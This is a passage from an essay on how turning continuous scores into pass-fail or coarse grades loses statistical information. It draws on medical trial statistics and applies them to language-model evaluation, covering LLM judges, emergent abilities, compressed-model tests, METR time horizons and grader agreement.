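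| 3 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.501 |
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 0.603 |
| 5 | 60%, and four of 10% | 0.597 |
| 5 | five of 20% | 0.641 |
| 10 | ten of 10% | 0.646 |
| Continuous | no ties | 0.647 |

The calculation assumes that the treatment changes the odds by the same ratio wherever the cut-off lies, which is true when the underlying score has a logistic distribution and the treatment shifts it. The relative efficiency is then close to

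1 − (p₁³ + p₂³ + …),

where each p is the share of patients in one category, averaged over the two groups. With two categories this is the same as the earlier 3p(1 − p) for the logistic distribution, and five equal categories keep 96 percent of the information. The 80/20 split keeps only 39 percent, so with a continuous outcome about 137 patients per group could do the work of 347.

Dividing the 20 percent who had the event into mild and severe cases gains almost nothing, whereas dividing the other 80 percent into two equal categories would raise the detectable ratio to about 0.62. By the same arithmetic, if 80 percent of a model's answers pass, an evaluator who wants to detect a general improvement should ask graders to separate adequate passes from excellent ones before separating bad failures from worse ones. The advice changes if the new model mainly removes the worst failures, because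 the odds ratio then differs across cut-offs.

### Splitting the measurement that explains the outcome

Much of the medical literature on dichotomizing is about predictors, which are measurements, such as age or a blood test result, that researchers use to explain an outcome. Evaluators do something similar when they divide prompts into "easy" and "hard" to see where a model struggles. Altman and Royston (2006) tell physicians in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a predictor at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. They draw on Cohen (1983) and MacCallum and colleagues (2002).

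The one-third figure is the familiar 36 percent loss, rounded down. If a predictor is normally distributed and linearly related to the outcome, splitting it in two multiplies the share of variation it explains by R(u), the same factor that applies to pass-fail grades. Cohen showed that the loss grows as the cut-off moves away from the mean.

Categorizing real data can lose more information than the formula predicts. Morera, Dane’el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, tested how accurately 612 people read food labels. Health literacy, scored from 0 to 9, explained 8.8 percent of the variation in accuracy. After the researchers split the scores into "low" (up to 6) and "high", it explained 2.0 percent, compared with the roughly 5 percent the formula predicts. Accuracy rose with health literacy at the lower scores, leveled off at 6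 and 7, and fell at 8 and 9. This curve probably accounts for much of the extra loss. Two categories can't show a curve, and the "high" category combined people who scored 7 with the less accurate people who scored 8 or 9.

Splitting measurements into two categories can also make a relationship look stronger by chance. Morera and colleagues recount that MacCallum's group simulated samples of 300 people with a true correlation of 0.10, and that the correlation rose after the split in over 28 percent of the samples. So an evaluator who runs the analysis both ways and finds a stronger result with two categories has little reason to think the categories removed noise.

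### Cut-offs chosen for the result

A researcher with continuous data can try several cut-offs and report the most impressive one. Altman and Royston say nobody should ever do this. The chosen cut-off tends to be the one where chance helped most, so the difference between groups comes out too large, the confidence interval too narrow, and the risk of a false positive too high. Searching for the best cut-off also can't recover the information lost by dichotomizing, although some analysts seem to believe it can, according to *State-of-the-art in selection of variables and functional forms in multivariable analysis* (2019).

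*The role of linerixibat in treating pruritus in primary biliary cholangitis* shows how much can depend on the choice of cut-off. Linerixibat is a drug for the itching that comes with a chronic liver disease. The review pooled two trials in which patients rated their worst itch on a numerical scale, and counted responders at three cut-offs.

| Improvement required | Responders on linerixibat | Responders on placebo | Pooled ratio of response rates | P value |
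|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 128 of 230 | 91 of 155 | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| 3 points | 121 of 230 | 67 of 155 | 1.25 | 0.05 |
| 4 points | 115 of 230 | 55 of 155 | 1.23 | 0.10 |

The pooled ratios differ from what the raw totals would give because they come from comparisons within the trials. The reviewers reported all three results. Someone who reported only the first would have concluded that the drug does nothing for itching, and someone who reported only the second could have presented it as a borderline success.

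An evaluator who grades from 1 to 5 can define a pass in four ways. Suppose two models are equally good, their grades are spread evenly over the scale, and the evaluator tests every definition at the 5 percent level and keeps the best result. The chance of a false positive is then about 15 percent. The remedy is to fix the pass mark before looking at the grades, or to report every cut-off, as the linerixibat reviewers did. Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012), in the cancer research checklist *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, ask researchers to describe how they determined their cut-offs. A report on a language model could do the same for its pass mark in one sentence.

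### Categories that leave confounding behind

A confounder is something that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. Researchers adjust for a confounder by comparing patients who are similar on it. If they first sort a continuous confounder into two categories, patients within a category still differ on it, and Altman and Royston warn that a substantial part of the confounding may remain. They cite Austin and Brunner (2004), who found that categorizing a continuous confounder raises the rate of false positives in logistic regression, the standard method for binary outcomes. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, say researchers should not dichotomize any explanatory variable in a regression model.

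Response length can cause the same problem in a model evaluation. Suppose an LLM judge adds half a point for each standard deviation of length, regardless of quality. If model A's answers are as good as model B's but one standard deviation longer on average, A leads by half a point. The evaluator tries to correct for this by splitting the answers into "short" and "long" at the midpoint between the models' average lengths, then comparing the models within each category.

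The correction removes less than two thirds of the false lead. Within both the long and short categories, model A's answers are still longer than model B's by 0.37 standard deviations, which leaves A with a false lead of 0.18 points. If the rest of each score varies with a standard deviation of one point, a test at the 5 percent level will wrongly show A to be better about 20 percent of the time with 100 answers per model, and about 70 percent of the time with 500. More data makes this error more likely because the test becomes better at detecting a difference that comes only from length.

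With answers sorted by length into five roughly equal categories, about 9 percent of the false lead remains. Using the actual word count in a regression removes all of it in this example, because the judge's preference is linear in word count. If the preference levels off for very long answers, the evaluator has to fit a curve.

However, adjusting for length may be a mistake. A patient's age is fixed before treatment, but a model determines how long its answers are. If longer answers score higher because they contain more of what the user needs, the adjustment removes a real advantage.

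### Cases on either side of the line

Splitting patients at a cut-off treats those just above and just below it as very different, though they are nearly the same. It also treats everyone above the cut-off alike. A comment on van Zwet's post gives the example of lipase, a blood enzyme that physicians measure to test for acute pancreatitis, with a cut-off of 300 units. A result above the cut-off multiplies the odds of disease by about nine, but that figure is an average over everyone above it. A reading of 301 is hardly any evidence of pancreatitis, while a reading of 3,000 is strong evidence.

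Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa use a cut-off of 0.4 to flag answers as critical, so an answer with a median harm score of 0.39 falls in the same category as one with a score of 0. A developer who studies only the flagged answers to learn what went wrong will overlook answers just below the cut-off, which may have the same fault.

Selecting cases by a cut-off causes another problem when measurements are noisy. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* warns that patients chosen for extreme readings may have less extreme readings the next time even without treatment, an effect called regression to the mean. The same effect occurs when a developer tests a new model only on the tasks that the old model failed. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks on any attempt. It will fail about 200 of them, and if the same model attempts those 200 again,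 it will pass about 160. The comparison is fair only if both models attempt the full set, or a set chosen without looking at either model's results.

### Binary decisions and binary data

Researchers dichotomize partly because physicians must decide whether to treat and regulators must decide whether to approve. An average difference of six points on a 100-point scale means little to someone who doesn't know the scale, and *Stratified Care for Musculoskeletal Conditions in Primary Care* points out that such an average doesn't show how many patients improved meaningfully. Moore, McQuay and Gavaghan argue in *Deriving dichotomous outcome measures from continuous data in randomised controlled trials* that pain scores are often far from a bell curve, so the mean describes them badly and the share of patients who got at least 50 percent relief may be more informative. A post in the statistics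 forum discussion *Dichotomization* (2026) traces responder analysis to regulators who wanted to know whether a drug's benefit was large enough to matter to patients.

The standard reply is that a binary decision does not require binary data. A commenter on van Zwet's post gives the example of a runner who either makes the Olympic team or doesn't, but whose coach still uses a stopwatch that shows seconds. Likewise, a company deciding whether to release a model can estimate the model's average quality from fine grades and apply a cut-off once, to that estimate, instead of to every answer.

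This reply is correct for decisions that depend on an average, but it doesn't settle cases like the hospital worried about injuries, which needs to know the share of answers beyond a limit. It also leaves open how to explain the result to readers. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, propose using one analysis to establish whether there is an effect and another to assess whether it is large enough to matter. For readers who prefer percentages, the software that Sauzet (2018) describes in *DistdichoR a R Package for the distributional dichotomisation of continuous outcomes* calculates them from the continuous data.

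The percentages may not be easier to understand, either. In another post in the *Dichotomization* discussion, a commenter asks whether 55 percent responders against 45 percent is a clinically significant difference. The reader has to judge a difference of ten percentage points instead of six points on a scale, and dichotomizing has reduced the trial's statistical power.

The difference between two percentages is also easily mistaken for the share of patients who benefit. Senn (2016), in *Painful dichotomies*, objects to a tweet announcing that only 10 percent of people with tension headaches benefit from paracetamol. A trial would find a response rate of 45 percent on placebo and 55 percent on the drug if the drug helped every patient by a quarter of a standard deviation, or if it helped one patient in ten a great deal and the rest not at all. Most trials can't tell these two cases apart,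 because each patient receives either the drug or the placebo and nobody sees how that patient would have responded to the other.

### Patients and model outputs

Evaluators of language models can compare two models on the same task, and they can give each model that task many times. If a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, repetition recovers some of the detail that pass-fail grades lose. Suppose a model's answers average half a standard deviation below the cut-off on one task and two standard deviations below it on another. A single attempt will probably fail on both. In ten attempts, the model will pass the first task about three times and the second usually not at all, so the evaluator learns that the model's answers were closer to passing on the first.

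Repeated runs are an inexpensive way to make up for the lost information when a program or an LLM judge does the grading. Van Zwet and colleagues call it unethical to burden more patients than necessary, but running a model 157 times instead of 100 involves no patients and may cost a few dollars. Their argument applies almost as strongly when physicians grade the answers or experts have to write each task. Repeated attempts at the same 50 tasks also provide little information about how a model would do on a new one.

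Giving both models the same tasks also prevents most confounding by the prompt, since neither model can get easier questions. Shared tasks benefit comparisons based on fine grades more than those based on pass-fail grades. Clinical trials show a similar pattern when researchers adjust for patients' baseline characteristics. *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (2026) reanalyzed 50 trials with 29,094 participants. Adjustment reduced the variance of the estimated effect by a median of 13.3 percent for continuous outcomes and 4.6 percent for binary ones.

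The biggest limit on the comparison with medicine is that graders of model behavior have no measuring instrument. With blood pressure, researchers can find how much information categorizing loses by analyzing the same readings both ways. Even those readings are a stand-in for other outcomes. Senn (2003) reminds trialists that blood pressure matters because it predicts strokes, kidney damage and heart disease, and argues that the continuous reading predicts them better than a dichotomized one. An evaluator who replaces "pass or fail" with "score from 1 to 100" is asking the grader for a different judgment. The grader may attend to other things, or choose numbers almost at random within a range that feels right. The evaluator has to test whether the finer score predicts anything better, such as what users do with the answer or what a panel of experts would decide.

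## Model comparisons that change with the scoring rule

A cut-off can make two models with the same average quality look different, and moving it can reverse which one looks better. For example, two models' scores might both follow a bell curve with a mean of 0, but with a standard deviation of 1 for the steady model and 2 for the erratic one. The objection to van Zwet's trial comparison uses these same two groups, and the table adds other cut-offs.

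| Cut-off | Steady model's outputs below it | Erratic model's outputs below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 40% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 16% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

With a pass threshold of −0.5, the steady model has the higher pass rate, 69 percent to 60, but with a threshold of 0.5, the erratic model leads 40 percent to 31. A developer would be wrong to read either result as a difference in average quality.

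The difference in rates matters most to someone worried about rare severe failures. If severe harm begins at −4, the erratic model causes it about 700 times as often, and a report that gave only the two equal averages would hide this. The erratic model also produces excellent answers more often, which matters to a user who can generate ten drafts and keep the best. Training can change a model's spread as well as its average, so evaluators should expect such cases. Reporting the pass rate at two or more cut-offs is an easy check, because if both models' scores follow bell curves, a change in which model leads means that their spreads differ.

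The same problem appears in school test data. The pseudonymous columnist Eduwonkette (2008) pointed out in *Why We Shouldn't Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement* that the average score on New York State's English test was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, while the share of proficient students rose from 68 to 71 percent. On a bell curve with a fixed spread, the average would have to rise by about 0.09 standard deviations, or 3 points, to produce that gain, and rounding could hide a rise of at most 1 point. The shape of the distribution must therefore have changed. The spread may have shrunk, or students just below the proficiency cutoff may have moved just above it while other students' scores fell. The average rose by 2 points in each of grades 3, 5 and 8, but the gains in the passing rate varied widely.

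The education statistician Andrew Ho argued at a 2009 conference that the share of proficient students, used alone, distorts nearly every important conclusion from large-scale tests, according to REL Midwest's *Connecting Research to Practice* (2021). This includes trends in gaps. Suppose two models' scores have the same spread, their means are one standard deviation apart, and the cut-off is halfway between the means. The models pass 69 and 31 percent of the time. If both improve by one standard deviation, they pass 93 and 69 percent of the time. The gap in pass rates falls from 38 points to 24, so the weaker model seems to be catching up, even though the two means are still one standard deviation apart.

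### Averages of Likert grades

A five-point scale reduces these problems, but an evaluator who averages the grades can still rank two models wrongly. In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) looked at articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales and found that every article that analyzed such ratings treated them as ordinary numbers. They show that this can produce false positives, missed differences and reversals, in which the group with the lower underlying mean has the higher average rating. Averaging several ratings does not fix the problem.

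Here is a small example of a reversal. Let the cut-offs between the five grades lie at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on the underlying scale. The steady model's answers have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1. The erratic model's answers are slightly better on average, with a mean of 4.2, but their standard deviation is 2. Out of 1,000 answers from each, the grader would give roughly these grades:

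| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6 | 61 | 242 | 383 | 308 | 3.93 |
| Erratic | 89 | 109 | 166 | 196 | 440 | 3.79 |

The steady model has the higher average grade (standard t-test, p ≈ 0.008). This ranking is wrong because the scale stops at 5. Many of the erratic model's best answers are far above the last cut-off but still count as 5s, while its poor answers get 1s and 2s. The cut-offs in this example are evenly spaced, so the ranking can be wrong even when the grader's steps in the middle of the scale are equal. The top and bottom grades have no outer limit, so a single number can't represent the answers in them well.

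An ordinal regression model avoids this by estimating the underlying scores and the cut-offs together. The usual kind, the ordered probit model, assumes bell curves, and for two models the calculation is short enough to do by hand. As in Syiem and Velloso's example, the shares of the grades fix the positions of the cut-offs. For the steady model, the shares below the four cut-offs are 0.6, 6.7, 30.9 and 69.2 percent, which gives

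−2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5.

For the erratic model, they are 8.9, 19.8, 36.4 and 56.0 percent, which gives

−1.35, −0.85, −0.35, 0.15.

Both rows give the same four cut-offs, each measured from one model's mean in that model's standard deviations. Neighboring cut-offs are 1 apart in the steady model's row and 0.5 apart in the erratic model's row, so the erratic model's standard deviation must be twice as large. In units of the steady model's standard deviation, the last cut-off is 0.5 above the steady model's mean and 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 above the erratic model's mean, so the erratic model's mean is 0.2 higher. This difference is significant, since its standard error is roughly 0.08. The same 2,000 grades therefore show the steady model to be significantly better under one analysis and the erratic model to be significantly better under the other.

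Real grades will not line up this neatly, so software finds the values that fit best. A tutorial by Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) shows how to do this in R. The analyst has to let the spreads differ, because the common version of the model assumes they are equal. In *Using Heteroskedastic Ordered Probit Models to Recover Moments*, Reardon, Shear and colleagues (2016) tested a version with unequal spreads on simulated and real school test scores. It recovered the groups' means and standard deviations from coarse categories without bias, except when the groups were small. For small groups, letting only some of the spreads vary can give smaller errors.

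The ordinal model's ranking isn't automatically the right one to act on, because it depends on an assumed bell curve. The curve determines how far above the last cut-off the erratic model's excellent answers are placed, though the grader made no distinctions there. An analyst could equally well stretch the lower end of the underlying scale, treating a terrible answer as much worse than a poor one, and the steady model would lead again. An evaluator choosing a medical chatbot would probably prefer the model with 6 answers graded 1 to the model with 89, whatever the means are. When the spreads differ this much, the full table of grades is more informative than either average.

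If the curves have the same shape and spread, averaging grades cannot reverse the order, but it can distort the size of a difference. With the cut-offs above and a standard deviation of 1, raising the underlying mean from 3 to 4 raises the average grade by 0.93, while raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.31. An evaluator who tries a new prompt on a weak and a strong model could conclude that it helps the weak model three times as much, when it helps both equally.

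### Sudden jumps in ability

The best-known dispute about scoring rules for language models is over "emergent abilities". Researchers had reported tasks on which small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly did well, at sizes that nobody could predict from the smaller models. This raised a safety concern, since a dangerous ability might appear without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

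Suppose an answer has 30 tokens (the words or word fragments a model produces one at a time) and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p³⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Expected wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3.0 | 4% |
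| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

As models improve, the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. All-or-nothing scoring sets the pass mark at zero errors, which is far from a weak model's error count. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 per token will probably get none of 100 questions right, so its score looks the same as that of a model with no ability.

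Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. They rescored the same outputs in two ways. On longer answers, performance jumped with model size when they counted only fully correct answers, but improved steadily when they counted the token edits needed to correct each answer. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the all-or-nothing measure. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. One required an exact match with the reference answer, and the other gave 1 if the model put its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

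Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump on purpose, using small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The errors these networks make shrink smoothly as the networks grow. But when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a suitable cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that real jumps are impossible, and they conceded that tokens are not independent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show discontinuities under other metrics, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script. It also questions the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench, which divides the total improvement by the typical step between neighboring model sizes. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent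 get only 8.5 on this measure, below the threshold for emergence, even though the last model scores 70 points higher than the one before it.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models and plotted performance against pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous score, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

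Their third measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, and it also improved before the turning point. Du and colleagues reply that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task. With four options, a model that guesses at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent has 0.75. The second model is no better at identifying the correct answer and scores better only because it is less confident. So although a pass rate can hide progress, a continuous score can show progress that has little to do with the ability in question.

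*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) describes how multiple-choice scoring loses information. The scorer takes the model's probability for each option's text, rescales these probabilities to sum to one, picks the largest, and records whether that option is correct. Each step makes the result harder to predict from the model's size. A model may give the right answer a higher probability than before but still fail the question because a wrong option's probability rose even more.

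*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two clusters, with some runs learning the task and others failing. To check whether the cut-off caused this, the study scored each run by its loss on the worst token, which varies continuously, and the clusters remained. Here the average is misleading, because a 50 percent success rate over all runs may not describe any individual run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked the Pythia models through training and connected such jumps in performance to when a model learns to attend to the specific earlier tokens the task requires.

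*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. That seems right. A jump in a pass rate is weak evidence of a jump in ability, so the first step is to score the same outputs on a continuous measure. If the jump also appears on that measure, it needs another explanation.

### Benchmarks scored both ways

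Developers often compress a model to make it run faster, and they need to know whether the compressed version is worse. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives one test for pass-fail grades and another for finer scores, so researchers can compare the two directly on the same outputs.

The pass-fail test, based on one that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the questions on which the two versions get different grades. If the versions are equally good, each of these questions is as likely to favor one as the other. In one comparison covering 25,282 questions, the original version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was right and the compressed version wrong 1,241 times, and the reverse happened 1,042 times. Accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points, but if the versions were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur only about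 twice in 100,000 tries. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples would miss many such losses. Kübler and colleagues calculate that, in a typical case, it overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

For finer scores they use a permutation test. The analyst subtracts the compressed version's score from the original's on every question and averages the differences. If the versions are equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A computer flips the signs at random many thousands of times and counts how often the average drop is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens in k of m rounds, the p-value is (k + 1)/(m + 1). The test doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve, and on pass-fail grades it gives almost exactly the same p-values as the coin test.

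Kübler and colleagues then scored two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the nearest correct reference answer. They analyzed the original scores, the scores converted to pass-fail at a cutoff of 0.5, and a record of only which version scored higher on each question.

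| Version | Average overlap | P value, full scores | P value, cut at 0.5 | P value, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.2% | – | – | – |
| 4-bit | 55.3% | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit | 58.2% | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

A developer who tests at the 5 percent level would reach the same verdict with every method. At the 1 percent level, only the full scores flag both versions, and the cut scores flag neither. The strength of such evidence grows with the square root of the number of questions, so the p-values give a rough estimate of relative efficiency. For the 8-bit version, the cut scores provide about as much evidence as the full scores would from a third of the questions. For the 4-bit version, the fraction is at most a sixth, since 100,000 rounds can't produce a p-value below 0.00001. These losses are larger than the bell-curve calculation predicts for a cut-off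 in the middle, even with shared tasks, but two comparisons on one benchmark can't establish a general figure. Overlap with a reference answer is also an imperfect sign of truthfulness. The full scores detect a change in wording more reliably, but the developer still has to decide whether that change matters.

The permutation test is also the right test when each question's score is an average over repeated attempts. OpenAI's evaluation software for its gpt-oss models runs every question 24 times, eight times at each of three levels of reasoning effort. Kübler and colleagues warn against counting these runs as 24 separate questions. If a model always gave the same answer to a question, more runs would add no information, but they could still shrink the coin test's p-value without limit.

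*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared fine and coarse scores for another purpose, choosing training data. Developers train small models on each candidate dataset and assume that the best dataset for a small model will also be the best for a large one. A benchmark helps with this if the gaps between models ("signal") are large compared with the random variation in one model's score near the end of its training ("noise"). Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score, such as the share of correct answers, with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. They checked how often models with 150 million parameters ranked pairs of datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion.

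| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Pairs in the same order, usual score | Pairs in the same order, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 21.0 | 64.6 | 93% | 93% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |

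On the two mathematics benchmarks, the usual score predicted the order no better than chance. Models this small solve almost none of the problems, so their pass rates cluster near zero, just as pass rates on a saturated test cluster near 100 percent. Where the small models could already answer many questions, as on ARC Easy, the finer score had less noise but didn't lead to better decisions. Bits per byte led to better decisions on 90 percent of the 30 benchmarks. It also improved predictions of a 13-billion-parameter model's score on 73 percent of them, but made predictions much worse on some others. The prediction error rose from 7.6 to 27.8 percent on SQuAD, a reading test, and from 3.5 to 18.6 percent on Jeopardy questions.

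These results make the finer score look somewhat better than it is. Heineman and colleagues rank the small and large models by the same measure, so 90 percent on Minerva MATH means that the small models' bits per byte predicts the large models' bits per byte. It doesn't show that bits per byte predicts which large model will solve more problems. Bits per byte also depends on the probability a model assigns to a reference answer, whereas the usual score grades the answer the model gives.

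### Why METR turns scores into passes and fails

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, deliberately discards fine scores in its best-known measurement. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on software tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's horizon, they assume that

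log [P(success) / P(failure)] = β (log h − log t),

which is the formula from item response theory with log h as the model's ability, log t as the task's difficulty and β in place of *a*.

The formula needs successes and failures. Many of the tasks are already binary, but others have a continuous score, such as how much faster a program runs after the model has worked on it. Kwa and colleagues convert these scores to pass or fail using a separate cut-off for each task, chosen to represent human performance. For most of these tasks, the cut-off is the target score the human professionals were trying to reach. For the seven machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

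Kwa and colleagues also ran the calculation on the continuous scores. This gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours, close to the 110 minutes that OpenAI's o3, a stronger model on these tasks, had under the pass-fail rule. They think the continuous version gets more information from the eight-hour RE-Bench tasks. With the human cut-off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 4 percent of its attempts at these tasks, and several older models passed none, so pass rates can't distinguish those older models from one another. But they also think the continuous version overstates the horizons of recent models, because on most tasks it is easier to average 0.5 than to match human performance in half of all attempts. A model that always scored 0.5 on a task with a cut-off of 0.8 would average 0.5 but never pass. The continuous version probably exaggerates the rate of progress too,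 because longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores.

The choice is reasonable because the horizon measures how often a model does a job as well as a professional, which requires a cut-off. The continuous scores, which METR's software has already produced, are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model made any progress on the hardest tasks. At least one of the paper's findings, that o3 lies above the long-run trend, holds under both scoring rules.

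A reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, suggests that equal steps on the vertical axis of METR's chart, to which METR kept adding models until May 2026, can represent very different increases in difficulty. They used pass-fail results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows both as the same tenfold step. They recommend publishing the horizons with a plot of human time against estimated difficulty, so that readers can see how much harder tasks get with each step.

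## Experiments that vary the number of grades

METR converts finer scores to passes and fails after grading, so the conversion doesn't affect the original judgments. Graders who know in advance that they can only choose "pass" or "fail" may judge differently, and many practitioners think they judge better. In *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), machine learning engineer Hamel Husain argues that two options force people to think clearly and make a decision, whereas a five-point scale lets them avoid deciding by choosing the middle. Husain also argues that pass-fail labels are more consistent, because people disagree about where a 3 ends and a 4 begins. Pass-fail labels are also quicker to assign, according to Husain, and Likert scales need larger samples to detect a difference.

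### Sample sizes and middle grades

Contrary to the claim about sample sizes, the bell-curve model implies that an evaluator needs fewer grades on a five-point scale with well-placed cutoffs than on a pass-fail scale. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 426 grades per AI model instead of 616.

The claim can still hold if graders are noisier when they use more grades. Five grades lose their advantage over pass-fail once they add about 45 percent to the variance of the graders' readings of quality. If pass-fail grading were free of error, the error on the five-point scale would have to be two thirds as large as the spread in quality among the outputs to cancel that advantage. Two readings of the same outputs would then correlate at only 0.69. Some graders are that noisy, but they also make errors when grading pass-fail.

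Husain may have another comparison in mind. Developers often choose a five-point scale to track small improvements, which take large samples to detect on any scale. Detecting a gain of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,700 grades per model on a five-point scale and about 2,500 on a pass-fail scale.

A grader who often chooses the middle grade can still preserve more information than one who grades pass-fail. Suppose a grader gives a 3 to 60 percent of outputs, splits the rest evenly between 2s and 4s, and never grades a worse output above a better one. These grades keep 78 percent of the information about average quality, compared with 64 percent for pass-fail at its best. The grader would have to give nearly 80 percent of outputs a 3 before pass-fail did better.

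The grades may not be in proper order, because a grader who writes 3 to mean "I can't tell" will give it to good and bad outputs alike. But forcing a choice only hides that uncertainty, since the resulting guess looks like every other label. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes grading software that gives the judge a separate "cannot assess" option, which at least records the uncertainty. LLM judges also don't always favor the middle grades. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 invented chatbot conversations for the paper, its grades on ordered scales clustered toward the extremes.

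### Why merging grades raises agreement

Husain's claim about consistency has the most supporting data, but they are easy to misread. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 outputs as fail, partial or full.

| | Second grader: fail | Second grader: partial | Second grader: full |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader: fail | 20 | 7 | 3 |
| First grader: partial | 7 | 20 | 8 |
| First grader: full | 2 | 8 | 25 |

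Two graders might score 100 outputs as fail, partial or full and agree on 65 of them. They disagree on 14 between fail and partial, 16 between partial and full, and 5 between fail and full. If an analyst then counts every partial as a fail, the 14 disagreements between those two grades disappear and agreement rises to 79 percent, although neither grader has changed a judgment. In the extreme case, two graders who pass every output agree 100 percent of the time, but their grades give the evaluator no information about the outputs.

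Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected from two graders who hand out the same numbers of each grade at random, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

In the example, pₑ is 0.30 × 0.29 + 0.35 × 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.36, or about 0.34, which gives a kappa of 0.47. This version of kappa counts a disagreement between fail and partial the same as one between fail and full. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the number of steps between the two grades. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted total to the weighted total expected by chance.

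| Measure | Three grades | Partial merged with fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 65% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Information kept, if grades were free of error | 80% | 60% |

Merging the grades raises two of the three measures of agreement. The third, weighted kappa, falls along with the information, because it counts near misses as partial agreement and merging turns each of them into either full agreement or full disagreement.

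Exact agreement between graders falls as the number of grades rises, even if they judge quality equally well on every scale. If two graders' judgments of quality follow bell curves and correlate at 0.8, they will give the same grade to 80 percent of outputs with two equal-sized categories, 65 percent with three and 47 percent with five.

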